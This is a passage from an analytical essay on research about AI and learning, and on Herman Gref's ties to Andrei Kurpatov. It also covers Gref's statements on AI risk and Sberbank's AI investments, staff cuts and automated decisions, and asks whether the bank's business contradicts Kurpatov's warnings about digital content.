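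Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, and measured their performance rather than their brain activity. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 percent, but in a later exam without it, those students scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The version with hints raised practice marks even more and largely avoided the loss, so most of the harm came from using a chatbot that would give students the answer.

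Adults can also learn less when they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with. "Dementia" would imply that people lose a skill they already had, whereas this experiment and the Turkish one show people failing to acquire a new one.

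Memory research suggests that people offload information selectively. In a Moscow State University dissertation, Gleb Vzorin (2025) reported four experiments with 1,239 people in total. Some examined the "Google effect", the tendency to remember less of what one expects to be able to look up. People recalled externally saved material worse only when they had set out to memorise it, and saving it made no difference when they came across it during another task. Vzorin also compared memory for a text's exact wording, detailed content and general meaning. The general meaning was preserved best, with both AI and older digital tools.

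This is more reassuring than Spitzer's view that the brain weakens whenever a device takes over some of its work. A person who forgets the wording of a saved document but remembers what it was about has lost little, as long as the document is still available. But Vzorin, citing other researchers, accepts that offloading can impoverish memory and thinking in the long run. His own experiments tested people after a short intervening task, so they can't show the effects of relying on a tool for years.

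## What did Gref endorse, and does Sberbank's business contradict the warning?

Gref's documented support for Kurpatov consists of a job and a platform. Sberbank hired Kurpatov while Gref was running the bank and has apparently kept him for more than seven years. Gref also moderated the Davos breakfast where Kurpatov spoke. Gref may well have commented there, but Tatarstan.ru quoted nothing he said. A search found no statement by Gref about Kurpatov or his ideas, and no sign of a disagreement between them.

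Kurpatov's job at Sberbank is stronger evidence of Gref's support than a speaking invitation, which a chief executive might offer once out of curiosity. A bank that employs someone for seven years presumably finds the work useful. But that work mostly concerns customers and managers, so Gref could value it without believing that phones are making people stop thinking.

The invitation to Davos is harder to interpret, because Gref's bank often hosted provocative guests. In 2018 he interviewed the robot Sophia there. That year Nassim Taleb, the essayist known for his theory of rare, unexpected "black swan" events, also spoke at Sberbank's session at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum. Taleb's later article for a Russian investment site was titled *You should worry when technology advances too fast* (2020). Gref did not necessarily agree with either guest.

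Such guests also suited Gref's public image. In *Футуристы в бизнесе* ("Futurists in Business"), a 2017 column for the Russian edition of Forbes, Alexey Firsov wrote that Gref's reputation had come to rest on his being a visionary. Gref had just announced that the bank did not need programmers, and he had earlier said the same of lawyers. Kurpatov, a psychotherapist with a dark theory of the digital age, would fit that image, but no source records why Gref chose him.

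The word "alliance" is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. Gref's bank gave Kurpatov a post, a budget and an audience, and Kurpatov contributed his expertise and fame. Nothing found so far establishes that Gref shares Kurpatov's view of phones.

### Gref's own views on the risks of technology

Gref's best-known remark about AI risk, that "we have all greatly underestimated this technology", was about AI's capabilities rather than its dangers. He made it at the World Youth Festival in southern Russia in March 2024. According to the festival's *We grossly underestimated artificial intelligence* (2024), he said people had thought that creativity would always remain human, and the previous year had proved them wrong. Asked about protecting data from AI, he mentioned the bank's "red team", hackers it pays to break into its products and find their weaknesses.

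He has since changed his account of what AI can do. In September 2026 he again said that creativity would remain beyond AI, as would a better understanding of people's needs and emotions, according to Lenta.ru's *Греф назвал остающиеся за человеком функции в эпоху ИИ* (2026). He also said that people would always decide what to do and why. He made his remarks to different audiences, and they don't form a settled theory.

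Gref's gravest warning was about weapons. At Sber's business breakfast in St Petersburg in June 2026, he said there was a huge risk that someone would try to use AI to gain a critical lead in military technology, and that this must not happen. He compared the period to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The quotation comes from *Herman Gref on AI military applications* on CEOInterviews, a site that collects executives' statements. The page cites a YouTube recording of the breakfast and gives the timestamp. A TASS (2026) report dated 5 June confirms that he spoke at the breakfast, but its selection of his key statements omits this one. No news report of the words was found, so the recording is the source to check.

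Gref's deputy at Sberbank, Alexander Vedyakhin, had already made the comparison in November 2025, when he said that countries with their own large language models were forming a new "nuclear club", according to Reuters' *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025). Vedyakhin presented membership as an achievement for Russia, whereas Gref was warning about one country pulling far ahead. Gref put Russia six to eight months behind China, which trailed the United States, so Russia was not the country most likely to gain such a lead.

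Gref came closest to Kurpatov's subject in November 2025, when President Putin asked how to motivate people, including children, to think if technology can answer any question. According to The Peninsula, a newspaper in Qatar, Gref agreed that there was no simple solution and that the whole community would have to help find one. He acknowledged the problem but did not bring up phones or online content.

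In October 2026 Gref also spoke in favor of human contact at a conference of the bank's corporate university. He said that if he lost his motivation, asking AI for advice would be the last thing he would think of. RIA Novosti's *ИИ не может понять внутреннее состояние человека, считает Греф* (2026) reported that he would go to a person instead, because he believes much of what matters is non-verbal and AI would not understand it. In the same talk he dismissed the idea that AI could yet escape human control, and said that people should fear the fraudsters who adopt it faster than everyone else.

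The two men's recorded concerns overlap only slightly:

| Risk | Kurpatov | Gref |
|---|---|---|
| Constant content weakens thinking | Central claim of the Davos address | No such warning found |
| People stop thinking because AI answers for them | No dated warning found | Agreed in 2025 that the problem has no simple solution |
| People lose close contact with one another | Called it "digital autism" | Prefers a person to AI for inner troubles, but no warning of a general decline found |
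| People reject authority and lose sight of the future | Warned of both in Davos | No such warning found |
| One side gains a decisive lead in military AI | No such warning found | Warned of it in June 2026 |
| Fraudsters exploit AI | No such warning found | Warned of it in October 2026 |
| Companies adopt AI too late | No such warning found | Warned of it in September 2026 |

Kurpatov's and Gref's outlooks differ most clearly in the last row. Kurpatov proposed in Davos putting some distance between people and their devices. Gref told companies that they could no longer wait for AI to become cheaper and more reliable.

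In June 2026 Gref also described, with evident approval, software agents that increasingly take on "cognitive functions". People would set goals, make decisions and answer for the results, according to www1.ru's *Gref Announces a New Era of Management*, which cites TASS. This business plan relies on cognitive offloading, which is closer to what worried Spitzer than to anything Kurpatov is known to have said in Davos.

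### What Sberbank has done with AI

Sberbank's AI budget has grown well beyond the often-repeated figure of $1 billion a year. Gref gave that number in July 2023, according to Interfax's *Investments in Artificial Intelligence provide threefold payback*. Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he put spending at just over 100 billion roubles for 2024 and 150 billion for 2025, with 350 billion planned for 2026, almost all of it for generative AI. That plan comes to about $4.2 billion at the exchange rate of November 2026.

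Sberbank clearly regards AI as very profitable, but outsiders can't tell how profitable it is, because the bank calculates the returns itself and its figures are inconsistent. In 2023 Gref said that each dollar invested in AI returned about three. A year later he said that each yuan invested in 2023 had returned seven. In November 2025 he put income from AI at 1.4 trillion roubles for 2024 and 2025 together, but three weeks later the bank expected 450 billion for 2025, according to Interfax (2025). That would leave an implausible 950 billion for 2024. The latest figure, from the bank's investor day, is about 1.5 trillion over three years, according to Сухоруков (2026) in *1,5 трлн рублей от ИИ, инвестиции в продление жизни, продажа активов*.

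Some of the savings came from dismissing people. The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff* (2025) reports that Gref announced the cuts on a Wednesday, at an AI conference that Putin also attended. The article's web address points to February 2026, but its text describes the cuts as due by the end of 2025. Interfax quoted Gref at the AI Journey conference on Thursday 20 November 2025, so the announcement was almost certainly on 19 November.

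The headline is also broader than Gref's words. He said that the bank had used an AI system to cut "20% of the staff we analyzed and identified as inefficient", not a fifth of all employees. The workforce fell by 4.4 percent, from 308,092 at the end of 2024 to 294,578 at the end of September 2025. A 20 percent cut would have removed more than 61,000 people. The net figure doesn't account for new hiring or the last three months of the year, but it makes the headline's version very unlikely. Putin objected, telling Gref that there were no inefficient employees, only badly managed ones.

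In February 2026 Gref said that AI made 99.9 percent of Sberbank's decisions on individuals and an average of 75 percent on companies, except for two products. A company typically got an answer in five to seven minutes. According to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026), he also said that losses were 60 percent lower than when people handled the process, and that the bank was "moving toward eliminating people from all processes".

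Interfax did not define "decisions". Gref's talk of losses suggests he mainly meant lending. If so, the 99.9 percent figure does not cover everything the bank does for a customer. The comparison of losses may also make the machines look better than they are, if the bank left its hardest cases to people.

Other projects are closer to Kurpatov's subject. HSE University has announced that its researchers and Sber trained neural networks to better predict users' preferences. In 2024 Gref said that people want to communicate with AI as they do with other people, and that Sber had begun building a personal assistant on its chatbot, GigaChat. If people come to prefer such an assistant to each other's company, the result would closely resemble the digital autism Kurpatov warns about.

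### Does the business contradict the warning?

A search found no named commentator who accuses Sberbank of inconsistency over Kurpatov. The nearest example is *MIT* (2026), an unsigned item from the Russian political news agency АПН. It set Gref's enthusiastic June remarks about agents taking on cognitive functions beside a four-week study of chatbots and fake news. The chatbots at first helped people spot false stories, but by the fourth week participants were worse at doing so unaided than they had been before. About a quarter believed their skill was improving while it was declining. The item was about AI, not Kurpatov's warning about phones.

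The charge that Sberbank's business contradicts Kurpatov's warning is an inference from the bank's own documents. If he is right that constant content is harmful, a company does more harm as it gets better at holding people's attention. Sberbank sells media services and wants users to feel attached to its products. Kurpatov's own Laboratory supplies the bank's recommendation systems, so he is helping it get better at holding attention.

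Sberbank's business would make it hypocritical only if it had accepted Kurpatov's warning, and there is no record that it did. The charge is stronger against Kurpatov, who certainly gave the warning and whose Laboratory does the personalising. Neither charge depends on whether the science is right, because acting against a mistaken belief can still be hypocritical.

A company may also study a harm in order to reduce it, as Sberbank already does with security through its red team. Gref has described a similar ambition for the whole business. In a China Daily interview, *Sber cuts out its own path in world of artificial intelligence* (Yuan, 2024), he rejected the "consumerist attitude toward the customer" and said he wanted AI to make people aware that they were making a decision, show them the options and explain the long-term consequences.

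Such a tool would encourage people to think, which is what Kurpatov wanted. But Gref added that it would let Sber build "a lifelong relationship of trust" that was good for people "and for us too". Trust can serve both sides, so the commercial motive does not discredit the idea. The problem is that none of the products on the Laboratory's public list has the stated aim of helping customers spend less time on their phones, and Sber has published nothing to show that it acts on Kurpatov's warning the way it acts on a security flaw.

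Most of Sberbank's automation doesn't conflict with the Davos address. A customer who gets a loan decision in minutes spends less time on a screen. The staff cuts and the 99.9 percent figure raise serious questions about jobs, fairness and who answers for mistakes, but Kurpatov's address wasn't about those questions. This defence applies to payments and loans but not to recommendations or entertainment, which succeed when people keep coming back.

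The balance between those businesses may change. In November 2026 Gref said the bank would give up unprofitable lines and keep only strategically important ones, according to Prime's *Сбербанк откажется от неприбыльных направлений бизнеса, заявил Греф* (2026). If the bank gave up media services, the charge that its business contradicts Kurpatov's warning would be much weaker.

Another possible defence is that executives needed the warning most, because their decisions affect thousands of people and many of them probably check their phones all day. Telling them to put the phone in another room is sensible whatever their companies sell. But Kurpatov's examples in Davos included children who are always online and young people who ignore each other on dates. They are customers, or soon will be, and the advice doesn't help them unless the executives also change their products.
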